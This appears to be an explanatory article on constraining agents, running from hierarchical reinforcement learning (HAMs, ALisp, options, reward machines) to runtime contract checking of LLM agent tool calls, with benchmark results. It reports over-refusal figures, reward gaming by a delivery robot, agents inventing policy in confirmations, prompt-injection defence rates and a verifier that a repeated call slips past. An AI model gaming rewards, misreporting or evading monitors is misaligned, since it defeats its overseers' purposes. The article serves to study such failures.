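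The refund agent's choice point is narrow in this sense, since it allows only a refund, a replacement or escalation. But the shop has no equivalent of P, the reference program that gives the right answer for every input, and if the owner could write one, the shop would not need an agent. Without such a program, no checker can search all possible requests and return the burnt heater as a counterexample. The owner has to think of that case beforehand or wait for a customer to complain, and then widen the procedure by hand.

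## Partial programs and options in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the checker used in program sketching. The programmer still fixes some steps, and the agent learns which of the remaining choices yield the most reward. The code repository *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, based on work by Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, calls the result the optimal "completion" of the partial program. A reward is usually easier to write than a checker, but weaker, because it only ranks policies and doesn't reject wrong programs.

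Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each transition. A *discount factor*, γ, is a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

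### Machines with open choices

Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, introduced *hierarchical abstract machines*, or HAMs. These machines are programs, and each state of a machine has one of four types:

- An *action* state carries out an action in the environment.
- A *call* state runs another machine as a subroutine.
- A *choice* state leaves the next machine state open, so it is a choice point.
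- A *stop* state ends the machine and returns control to the machine that called it.

For example, a machine that repeatedly chooses between right and down excludes every policy that ever goes up or left. A machine can also have no choice states, which makes it a complete script, or it can permit every action at every step.

Parr and Russell tested the idea on a maze with about 3,600 states and obstacles in its hallways. A robot starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 5 for reaching the goal. Each move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot slips sideways.

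Parr and Russell's program for the robot has three levels. The top machine chooses a direction at each intersection or corner. Below it, four machines, one for each direction, move the robot along a hallway. When the robot meets an obstacle, it chooses among four strategies, two that back away from the obstacle and two that follow a wall around it. The lowest machines carry out the chosen strategy one move at a time. Parr and Russell knew that following a wall fails at some concave obstacles, and that backing away always works but can waste time. They didn't need to know which strategy suited which obstacle, because the robot could learn that.

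### Combining the machine with its environment

The robot's position alone doesn't determine what it may do next. It could be on the same square while following a wall or while backing away, and the program would require different moves. Parr and Russell therefore combine the machine H and the environment M into a single process, H∘M:

1. Each state of H∘M is a pair: an environment state and a machine state.
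2. In an action state, the machine fixes the action. The environment changes as usual, and the machine moves to its next state.
3. In a choice state, the agent selects the next machine state, and the environment stays the same.
4. Actions in the environment earn their usual reward, and choices inside the machine earn nothing.

For the refund agent, a combined state might be "the heater caught fire on day 31, and the agent has reached item 3".

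Parr and Russell prove that an optimal policy for H∘M gives the best policy for M among those the machine permits. Let V(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π. Then

max V(π) over the permitted policies ≤ max V(π) over all policies

because the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. The two are equal if the machine permits an optimal policy. If it does not, the theorem puts no limit on how much reward the author has given up.

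Parr and Russell also prove that a smaller process, containing only the choice points, has the same optimum, which makes the method practical. The agent has nothing to decide outside the choice points because only one action is possible there. The smaller process is a *semi-Markov* decision process because the time between choice points varies.

### HAMQ-learning

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of numbers. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward for taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Parr and Russell's version, HAMQ-learning, keeps entries only for choice points. Between choice points, the agent adds up its rewards. After each action with reward r, it updates two running totals:

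R ← R + B · r

B ← B · γ

When it reaches the next choice point, it corrects the entry for the choice it made at the last one:

Q(s, m, a) ← Q(s, m, a) + α · (R + B · V(s′, m′) − Q(s, m, a))

It then resets R to 0 and B to 1.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s, m | environment state and machine state at the last choice point |
| a | the choice the agent made there |
| R | discounted reward since that choice |
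| B | accumulated discount since that choice |
| s′, m′ | environment state and machine state at the new choice point |
| V(s′, m′) | the highest Q-value among the choices now available |
| α | the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate |

Suppose every move gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. At an obstacle, the robot chooses to back away, which has a current Q-value of 4. It reaches the next choice point after three moves, so R = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and B = 0.9³ = 0.729. If the best choice there has a Q-value of 10, the new estimate is −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. This is 0.58 above the old one, and since α is 0.5, the Q-value rises by half the difference, to 4.29.

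Parr and Russell prove that the agent's choices converge to the best permitted ones with probability 1 if it explores enough and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

### How much faster the agent learned

In their first experiment, Parr and Russell gave a standard planning algorithm a full model of the maze, and it found the optimal policy in 4,544 seconds. With the HAM, it found a good policy in 185 seconds, plus 866 seconds to transform the model with code they describe as rather underoptimized. The total was still less than a quarter of the original time.

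In the second experiment, the robot had no model and had to learn from experience. Ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 steps to reach the performance that HAMQ-learning reached after 270,000, and it still performed worse than HAMQ-learning after 20,000,000 steps. In theory, the unrestricted learner eventually does at least as well, since every policy is open to it, but in this experiment the time spent searching the larger set of policies hurt its performance more than the HAM's restrictions hurt the other learner's.

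Parr and Russell note that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put into the HAM. Their figures leave out the time spent writing the program, which had 37 machines. They also come from one maze, whose layout suited a program organised around hallways and intersections.

### ALisp

Plain HAMs are laborious to write. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) illustrates this with a robot that delivers mail in a building, patrols four places for occasional rewards, and has to keep its battery charged and its camera lens clean. With a plain HAM, the programmer must write a separate routine for crossing a room in each direction and add a check for a dirty lens after every state of every machine.

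Andre and Russell added features from ordinary programming to HAMs. *Parameters* let one routine handle every direction. *Interrupts* pause a routine and later resume it, for example to clean the lens. *Aborts* stop a routine permanently, and *memory variables* store information for later. With these features, nine machines replaced 63 in the delivery task, and seven replaced Parr and Russell's 37 in the maze. The features only saved the programmer work, and learning was no faster than with an equivalent plain HAM.

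Andre and Russell then built these ideas into the programming language Lisp. The result, *ALisp*, is essentially Lisp with added constructs for open choices. Russell (2012), in *Life*, a keynote talk, gave an example from a game in which peasants collect wood and gold. The routine for wood amounts to this:

1. Choose a forest.
2. Walk to it.
3. Get wood.
4. Walk back to the base.
5. Drop off the wood.

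Walking is a separate routine that repeats until the peasant arrives. At each step, the peasant chooses a compass direction or waits. Russell also showed an ALisp program that consists only of repeatedly choosing any basic action. This program restricts nothing, so writing a task in ALisp does not by itself limit the agent.

A partial program also tells the agent how far it has got in the task. Moving towards the forest makes sense when the program has reached the step of walking there, but the agent could not tell from the map which step it was on. The program also shows which facts the agent can ignore, such as the amount of gold in store when a peasant is walking. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed how an agent can ignore such facts and still find the best policy the program permits.

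Marthi (2005), in *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, extended ALisp to agents that control several things at once, such as a group of peasants. If one peasant brings back gold while another does nothing, a shared reward also reinforces doing nothing. Russell addresses this by splitting the reward, so that each peasant's part of the program learns mainly from what that peasant did.

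### Faster learning from the same reward

This research was meant to speed up learning, not to reduce specification gaming. At every choice point, the agent still picks whatever it expects to maximise its reward. If the reward is flawed, the agent looks for the best way to exploit the flaw within the limits of the program.

Andre and Russell saw something similar with their delivery robot. They wrote its program on the assumption that it should patrol the four places whenever there was no mail. But late mail was penalized so heavily that the robot could get more reward by waiting in the mail room. The program sent the robot on patrol by calling a routine named Nav, which was supposed to take it to a given destination but left the route open. The robot learned to make choices inside Nav that kept it in the mail room, so it followed the program throughout without patrolling.

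Andre and Russell then changed the program to forbid loitering. The robot travelled to its destinations as intended, and earned less reward.

Whether the loitering was specification gaming depends on what the building's owner wanted. If prompt mail mattered most, the robot had found a better method than its programmers had. If the patrols had a purpose that the reward left out, such as deterring thieves, the robot had defeated that purpose. Andre and Russell suggest examining what the agent has learned and adjusting the program, which requires somebody to look at the agent's behaviour as well as its score. The program allowed the loitering because it left the agent enough choice inside Nav to change what the routine did.

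### Options

Twenty years before *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined a looser kind of structure called an *option*. An option is a course of action that can last many steps, and it has three parts:

- a *start condition*, the set of states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a *policy*, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a *stopping condition*, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

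An option for opening a door, for instance, could start wherever there is a door. Its policy would be to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option would end once the door was open. A basic action is also an option, one that always ends after one step. The agent can therefore use the same method to choose either a single step or a long routine.

Adding options to the basic actions restricts nothing. The agent can ignore the options, so every policy it had before is still available. Options don't raise the best achievable reward either, because each one only produces a series of basic actions that the agent could have chosen one at a time. If A is the set of basic actions, O a set of options and V\* the highest achievable expected reward, then

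V\*(A and O) = V\*(A), but V\*(O alone) ≤ V\*(A)

The loss can be large when the agent has no basic actions. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms and gave the agent eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. When the goal was in a hallway between rooms, a planner that used only these options found an optimal policy in two rounds of calculation. In the same two rounds, a planner that used only basic actions found accurate values only for squares near the goal. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the options alone could not reliably reach it, because they only led to hallways. The best the agent could do was travel back and forth between hallways until it happened to land on the goal.

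The same applies to the refund agent's tools. Suppose the owner adds a tool called "standard refund", which checks the order and the refund rules before it pays. If the agent can still use the ordinary payment tool, the new tool may save it time but doesn't restrict what it can do. The owner would have to remove the ordinary payment tool to do that, and then the agent couldn't make justified payments that "standard refund" doesn't cover.

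Sutton and colleagues cite research in which adding options slowed planning. They also show that an agent can get more reward by interrupting an option when another course of action looks better. Interruption is sensible when an option exists only to save computation, but it would be a mistake for a routine that contains a safety check, since the agent could leave just before the check whenever doing so would increase its reward.

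### Best as a whole or best part by part

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy for a task that an author has divided into parts. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies the structure permits. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each part is the best solution to its own subtask, given how the parts below it behave. HAMQ-learning finds a hierarchically optimal policy, while Dietterich's method, MAXQ, is designed to find a recursively optimal one.

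Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower door. The robot starts three moves from the upper door and one from the lower, so the whole trip takes five moves by the upper door and seven by the lower. But if the first subtask is just to leave the room as quickly as possible, the robot takes the lower door and uses two more moves than necessary, even though it completes each subtask optimally.

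The programmer can fix this by giving the first subtask an extra reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower door. But the programmer must then know in advance how good each door is, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn. Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because it lets the robot learn each subtask without considering what comes next, and reuse it elsewhere.

A badly defined subtask can also stop the robot from ever finishing. Suppose the second subtask ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. Dietterich calls this a very natural definition, since it resembles the one for the first room. But from most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever, even though each subtask succeeds every time. Dietterich reports that such mistakes were easy to make in the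 MAXQ experiments and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

The refund agent could fail similarly if its developer scored each item of the procedure separately. An agent rewarded for completing item 1 quickly might open the customer's most recent order, even if the complaint was about an earlier one.

### Reward machines

An author can also put the structure into the reward and leave the agent's actions unrestricted. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *reward machine* as a set of states with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. The current state determines how the machine rewards the agent's next action.

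In one example, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The reward machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to a second state when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the task ends with no reward. The same movement into the office therefore earns 1 if the robot has coffee and nothing if it doesn't.

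Programmers normally hide the code of a reward function from the agent, which receives only the resulting numbers. Toro Icarte and colleagues let the agent use the reward machine's structure, so after each move it can also work out what would have happened if the machine had been in each of its other states. A robot that arrives at the office without coffee learns that this earns nothing, but it also learns a route to use once it has the coffee. With tabular Q-learning, this method converges to an optimal policy.

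That guarantee covers all policies, because a reward machine doesn't prevent any action. The robot can still trample the decorations, but it will earn nothing. The reward also depends on a *labelling function*, the code that reports which events have occurred. If this code reports a delivery when the robot has only passed the door, the robot can earn the reward without delivering anything.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried treating each step between machine states as an option. The robot learned quickly, but it went to the nearest coffee station even when another was better placed for the trip to the office. As in the two-door problem, it had learned to finish the first part as soon as possible.

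Large tasks need large reward machines, so Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, let reward machines call one another, much as HAMs do. They prove that, under certain conditions, an equivalent single machine needs exponentially more states.

### Language models that write the structure

People wrote the HAMs and ALisp programs by hand, and in a 2012 talk Russell listed the source of such programs as an open question. Language models are one possible source. *ARM-FM* (2025) prompts a model to write a reward machine from a task description and to give each state a plain-language instruction that a person can read and edit.

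*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write options, which the paper calls skills. The method was tested on Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. GPT-5 reads a description of the game and proposes a list of skills. For each skill, GPT-5 specifies what must be true before it starts and what will be true when it ends, and writes code for the stopping condition and the reward. A planning program puts the skills in order, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each.

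| Task | SCALAR | Best ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a diamond (simpler version of the game) | 88.2% | 46.9% |
| Enter the dungeon | 58.4% | 96.5% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines, below the dungeon | 9.1% | 0% |

SCALAR did worse at entering the dungeon because its agent had practised only the skills on the list. Players can reach the dungeon without fighting the zombies and skeletons above ground, so the list left out fighting them. The other agents earned rewards for fighting, and what they learned helped them survive in the dungeon. Supporters of open methods predict this kind of loss of capability.

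The outline explains only part of the improvement. The ordinary learners earned the same reward for every achievement in the game, including many unrelated to diamonds, while SCALAR trained only towards its target. SCALAR could also restart practice from saved points deep in the game. Without this feature, its success rate in the Gnomish Mines fell from 9.1% to 1.3%.

GPT-5 also made mistakes in the skills. It estimated that the agent needed 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before mining a diamond, when 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron were enough. SCALAR corrects such errors by showing the model trajectories in which the agent succeeded and asking it to revise the skill. In another task, the agent had to survive for about 600 steps while a plant grew, which the game's manual did not mention. SCALAR succeeded about nine times in ten with these corrections and never without them. They work because the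 game reliably shows whether the agent has the diamond or has eaten the plant.

Zabounidis and colleagues avoid some of the problems with part-by-part learning by letting later rewards count towards earlier skills. The agent learns not to rush for iron if this would leave it weak and next to a monster, even though the skill for collecting iron would count as complete. But the order of the skills stays fixed, so the agent starts looking for the entrance to the mines only after it has killed eight orcs, although it could do both at once.

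They also suggest a safety measure in which software blocks every action that a skill's specification never requires, to prevent certain behaviour even in unfamiliar conditions. SCALAR doesn't yet do this. The specification would also have to be correct. If a model leaves out the agent's need to eat and sleep while a plant grows, the software might block both.

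## Rules on the order of actions for language-model agents

The blocking measure suggested for SCALAR would allow an agent only the actions its specification requires. A specification could instead give the goal, state what must or must not happen along the way, and allow everything else. For example, the owner of the online shop could ask the agent to resolve refund requests fairly, and add that it must not pay before an approval and must send a confirmation after each payment.

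Unlike an enforced procedure, such rules allow any action they don't forbid. If their author forgets to mention escalation, the agent can still escalate the burnt heater, but it can also do anything harmful that the author forgot to forbid.

### Systems that fix the path

Much of the earlier work on language-model agents set stricter rules on the order of actions. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, treats a task as a *state machine*, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. To answer a question from a database, the software first lists the tables. The model then inspects their columns, writes a query and checks the result, with separate instructions for each stage. If a command fails, the model moves to an error stage.

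Wu and colleagues compared the state machine with ReAct, a common method that uses one prompt to make the model alternate between writing thoughts and taking actions. They also rewrote the ReAct prompt to describe a workflow similar to the state machine's.

| Success on 1,034 database tasks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | 60.2% |
| ReAct with the workflow in its prompt | 57.7% | 57.9% |
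| StateFlow | 63.7% | 69.3% |

The written workflow helped the weaker model and slightly hurt the stronger one, while the state machine helped both. The state machine also cut the cost of the GPT-4 run from $147 to $36, mainly because each stage needs only short instructions. Both models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how much current models would gain.

*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a decision graph in which each node is an action and each edge is a condition. At each node, the software offers the model only the tools that the next nodes use. On 134 household chores in a text game, GPT-4 succeeded 88.8% of the time with the graph and 84.3% with ReAct. When asked to examine an object under a desk lamp, the model sometimes picked up the lamp instead. Hiding other tools could not prevent this mistake because both actions use the same "take" tool.

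*FLAP* (Roy, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) intervenes while the model is writing its plan. The software looks ahead at several possible continuations and favours those whose prerequisites are already in the plan. An agent booking a flight, for example, needs airport codes before it can search. With a small model, Mistral-7B, the share of tool calls that broke such dependencies fell from 40.3% to 3.6%, but the share of workflow steps out of order rose from 3.1% to 6.5%. The method needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which may not be available for closed models. The paper tests only plans made in advance, with no customer who changes their mind halfway through.

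All three systems need an author who knows a good way to do the task. Writing a rule such as "no payment before approval" takes much less knowledge, because the author only has to know what would be unacceptable.

### Contracts for tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that enforces rules of this kind. ContrAgent sits between an agent and its tools and checks each proposed call against the rules before the tool runs, based on the trajectory so far. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same trajectory always gets the same verdict.

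The rules consist of *predicates*, which are yes-or-no tests that an ordinary program can carry out:

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| Call(refund) | the agent calls the refund tool |
| Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 | the amount in the call is at most $42 |
| Cnt(refund) ≤ 2 | the agent has called the refund tool at most twice |
| OutHas(lookup, "delivered") | the result of the lookup contains "delivered" |

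*Linear temporal logic* combines the predicates into statements about a whole trajectory. ContrAgent uses a version for finite trajectories, because an agent's session ends. It has four main operators:

- **G** p: p is true at every action from now on.
- **F** p: p is true now or at some later action.
- **X** p: p is true at the next action.
- p **U** q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every action until then.

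Each rule is a *contract* with an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption covers what the agent's surroundings must supply, such as valid authorisation data from the shop's policy service. The guarantee covers what the agent must do in return, such as keep refunds within the authorised limit. A session satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. If the policy service sends invalid data, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption, so investigators know to check the service rather than the agent.

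An author can write the formulas by hand or have a language model draft them from a policy document. If a model drafts them, the system translates each formula back into ordinary English so that a person can review it.

### Refusing a $50 refund

In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, an approval must come before any refund, and the limit is $42. With shortened names for the predicates, the guarantee amounts to

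(¬refund **U** approval) ∧ **G**(refund → amount ≤ 42)

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then". Every formula in this logic has an equivalent *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trajectory one action at a time. This one needs three states:

| Current state | Approval | Refund up to $42 | Refund above $42 | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
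| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Violated | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the agent has obtained an approval and now proposes a refund of $50:

1. ContrAgent evaluates the predicates. The call is a refund, and its amount is not at most $42.
2. The automaton would move from Approved to Violated, and nothing the agent did later could repair that.
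3. ContrAgent therefore blocks the call before the refund tool runs.
4. It deletes the rejected call from its record, so the automaton stays in Approved and the agent can try something else.
5. It sends the agent a message that names the contract and explains the problem. Where possible, the message also gives a replacement or the next action required.

If the approval were missing, for example, the message could be an instruction for the agent to check the policy first. The author can also have ContrAgent redirect the call to a safe alternative or refer the case to a person.

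Even this short rule contains traps for its author. The **U** operator requires an approval to occur at some point. If the agent rightly refuses to refund the worn coat and never seeks approval, the session ends in Waiting, which counts as a violation. The shop would need a weaker version that also accepts sessions without refunds:

(¬refund **U** approval) ∨ **G** ¬refund

where ∨ means "or". Xiao and colleagues use this form in another of their examples.

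A single approval also permits every later refund in the session, including refunds for other orders. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) favours a richer logic that can require an irreversible action on any object to have a prior approval for that same object. ContrAgent's logic has no "for each", but it can compare a field in a call with a stored value, such as an account number. The $42 limit applies to each call, so two refunds of $25 would pass unless the author also limits the number of refunds.

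### Duties and conflicts

Software can enforce a prohibition by blocking the action that would break it. Duties are harder to enforce. For example, the rule **G**(refund → **F** confirmation) requires a confirmation at some point after each refund, but the agent can't break it while the session continues, because it might still send one. ContrAgent keeps the duty pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent does nothing, but the shop has already paid the refund by then.

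The author can set a deadline by replacing **F** with **X**. ContrAgent will then reject anything except a confirmation as the next action after a refund. This makes the duty enforceable, but it prevents the agent from first checking that the payment went through. *MENTOR* (2026), a similar system, instead blocks the call that ends the agent's task until the agent has met its obligations. The agent can then choose when to send the confirmation but can't finish without it.

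Rules can also contradict one another, especially when different departments write them. ContrAgent checks whether any session could satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees together. If none could, it finds the smallest groups of contracts that conflict, so an author with 60 contracts may need to examine only two. For example, it reports a conflict if one contract requires an approval in every session and another forbids the agent to contact anyone who can approve, unless the contracts' assumptions exclude each other. If one contract assumes that the caller has staff permission and the other assumes that the caller does not, the two never apply together.

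This test can miss conflicts that only arise after a particular event. For example, one rule might require the agent to send a confirmation immediately after a refund, and another might require it to write a log entry immediately after a refund. The agent cannot obey both once it has paid a refund. But a session with no refunds satisfies both rules, so the test finds no contradiction.

### The test on customer-service procedures

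Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the tasks in *AgentOrca*, an earlier version of the benchmark. Each request has conditions. To book a driving test, for example, the customer must be old enough, be eligible and choose a valid time. A program generates some versions of the request that meet every condition, which the agent should carry out, and others that fail one condition, which it should refuse.

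The experiment covered 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The agent ran on Google's gemini-2.5-flash. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not go through.

| Set-up | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
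| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Rules enforced by ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Without a procedure, the agent completed most permitted requests but also carried out about two thirds of the forbidden ones. With the procedure in its prompt, it avoided most forbidden actions but also refused many permitted ones. This over-refusal was worst for hotels, where success fell from 100% to 30%. The second model blocked so much that its high safety score has little value.

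ContrAgent avoided over-refusal because it did not add the procedure to the prompt. The agent tried what the customer wanted, and the software stopped the calls that broke a rule. Success fell most in healthcare, from 90% to 83%, where the agent received a message about a blocked call and could have tried again but didn't.

Over-refusal increased with the number of conditions in the procedure:

| Number of conditions | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
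|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, procedure in the prompt | 87% | 62% | 73% | 48% | 18% |
| Success, enforced rules | 78% | 77% | 86% | 83% | 100% |
| Safety, procedure in the prompt | 100% | 98% | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| Safety, enforced rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

For procedures with one or two conditions, the prompt was just as safe and let the agent complete more permitted tasks. A shop with two simple refund rules may therefore gain little from temporal logic, at least if its model follows instructions reliably.

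A weaker model may not follow a procedure in its prompt. Switching to gemini-2.5-flash-lite lowered safety from 94% to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt, while safety with enforced rules stayed at 98%. Success with enforced rules fell from 90% to 68%, since software can stop a weak agent from breaking a rule but can't make it competent. These results matter to businesses that choose small models to save money.

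### How far to trust these results

Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the same procedures that SOPBench uses to decide which tasks are permitted. The 98% result therefore shows that ContrAgent can enforce rules that already exist in a precise form, but not that a shop could turn its own policy document into equally good rules. People inspected the contracts before the experiments, and Xiao and colleagues leave fully automatic translation to future work.

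The contracts did less well in a second test. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded trajectories in which various models had done something forbidden, and the contracts caught 75.1% of them. They attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts did not cover. In such cases, an agent that hasn't read the procedure may carry out the forbidden action. A shop could also put the most important rules in the prompt, but the experiment didn't test contracts and prompt rules together, so it is unclear how much over-refusal would return.

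The contracts rarely blocked harmless behaviour. They wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of recorded safe trajectories for 19 of the 23 models, and at most 4.5% for any model.

Over-refusal also seems to depend on the model and the procedure's wording. In a separate study, *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the official procedure for SOPBench's banking tasks in its prompt. The model completed 74.4% of the permitted tasks and correctly handled only 68.6% of the forbidden ones, so its main fault was refusing too little. Gemini, also with the procedure in its prompt, had scored 58% on permitted banking tasks and 100% on forbidden ones. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the procedure as program-like text, DeepSeek's score on forbidden tasks rose to 93.0%, while its completion rate for permitted tasks fell only slightly, to 71.8%. Rewriting the procedure can therefore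 achieve some of what ContrAgent achieves by enforcement.

Yu and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark. They excluded nine permitted banking tasks that no agent had completed in earlier tests, and confirmed that simulator errors affected two of the three kinds of request in those tasks. Such faults may help explain why Gemini completed only 70% of permitted banking tasks even without a procedure.

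The researchers have an interest in the outcome. Xiao and Liu both list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and they derived ContrAgent's code from the company's open-source software. Sponsio advertises "unbreakable, deterministic agent contracts" enforced in under 0.01 milliseconds. In the paper, the median time was that low only in a synthetic test with a single contract. On SOPBench, with dozens of contracts, the median was about 0.1 milliseconds per call, which is still negligible next to the time a language model takes. "Unbreakable" is harder to reconcile with the quarter of forbidden trajectories that ContrAgent missed.

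### What the rules cannot catch

A contract can test only what its predicates can detect. If an employee approves refunds without reading the requests, the agent can refund the worn coat and still satisfy every rule. It can also satisfy the rules by choosing a replacement when a refund would have been kinder, or by escalating every case to avoid making a decision.

A permitted call can also carry false content. The rule that requires a confirmation checks that the agent sends a message and can search it for particular words, but it cannot verify that the explanation is honest. An agent could send the confirmation on time and include an invented company policy, as some agents did in the vending-machine experiment.

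*AgentLTL* (2026) narrows this gap with a rule that every entity named in an answer, such as a person or a product, must appear in the result of some tool call. The rule would catch an agent that cites an order number it never looked up, but not one that looks up the right order and then misstates why the customer cannot have a refund.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. ContrAgent treated addresses and other targets that came from such text as untrusted, and blocked calls that used them unless the task required them. Across recorded attacks on 22 models, this cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted the agent to include something in its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made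 a harmful call using values that were themselves legitimate.

Yu and colleagues point out that strict controls may block justified actions, because customers change their goals and evidence can arrive in several valid orders. Their system delivers the procedure one piece at a time and records departures from it without preventing them. They still recommend strict controls on irreversible actions, which would include the shop's payments.

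### A verifier that follows the whole workflow

Some procedures mostly concern what the agent says and asks before it changes anything. When a customer's phone has no signal, a support agent may have to diagnose the fault, give an instruction and check the result without altering the customer's account. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue in *POLICYGUIDE* that a check on account changes comes too late for such tasks. They prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee compliance only if it runs before every action that could be the agent's first departure from the procedure.

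PolicyGuide turns a company's policy into a graph of the permitted conversation. Each time the customer writes, a second language model finds the agent's place in the graph, stops at the first requirement the agent hasn't met, and sends the agent an instruction for what to do next. The software stores the agent's place between turns, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of it.

Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, another set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. They compared it with PolicyGuard, an earlier system of theirs that reads the whole conversation but intervenes only when the agent tries to change something. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed successfully in all four attempts.

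| System | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The improvement was concentrated in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two areas. In retail, the difference was not statistically significant. Outlining the whole conversation therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the order of steps is important.

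Giving the agent the same graph in its prompt, without the verifier, worked much less well. On a set of 40 retail tasks, the share completed in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. The entire drop came from tasks that required the agent to make a change. This resembles the over-refusal in the SOPBench experiment, although the agent may also have lost its place in the graph.

PolicyGuide covers more of the agent's behaviour than ContrAgent but offers weaker guarantees. Its verifier is a language model and can misjudge whether the agent has met a requirement. It also adds about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation. After blocking an unauthorised change once, the software stops blocking until the customer writes again, to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly. An agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call will therefore get through.

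Kang and colleagues suggest adding deterministic monitors for requirements an author can state formally. The shop could have software enforce the approval and the refund limit on every call, and use a verifier of this kind to check whether the agent asked about the burnt heater before it offered a replacement.

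## Rewarding steps instead of results in training

ContrAgent and PolicyGuide restrain a model without changing it. Other researchers think an agent's training matters more than the wording of its task. Suppose the shop's agent earned its training rewards from customer ratings. Over thousands of cases, it would have learned that refunds please people, and a line in its prompt about the refund rules would have to overcome that habit. If the developer had rewarded careful checking instead, the prompt would have less to overcome.

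*Outcome supervision* means scoring the result of a task, and *process supervision* means scoring the steps that led to it.

### From mathematics to agents

Process supervision of language models began with mathematics. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues extended it in 2023 by having people label every step in a large set of solutions. Such labels can train a *process reward model*, which scores the steps of new solutions. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), human labels were expensive, so researchers estimated them automatically, though the estimates were often worse than human labels. One method was to have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it succeeded.

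A simpler method has since become standard in mathematics and coding. If a program can check the final answer, the developer can reward correct answers and ignore the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised this method with its R1 model.

Long agent tasks have revived interest in rewarding steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that a single reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier signal about each step as tasks get longer. If an agent takes 40 actions and a customer complains, the reward doesn't show which action was wrong. Most agent training still supervises only whole trajectories, according to *AgentProcessBench* (2026).

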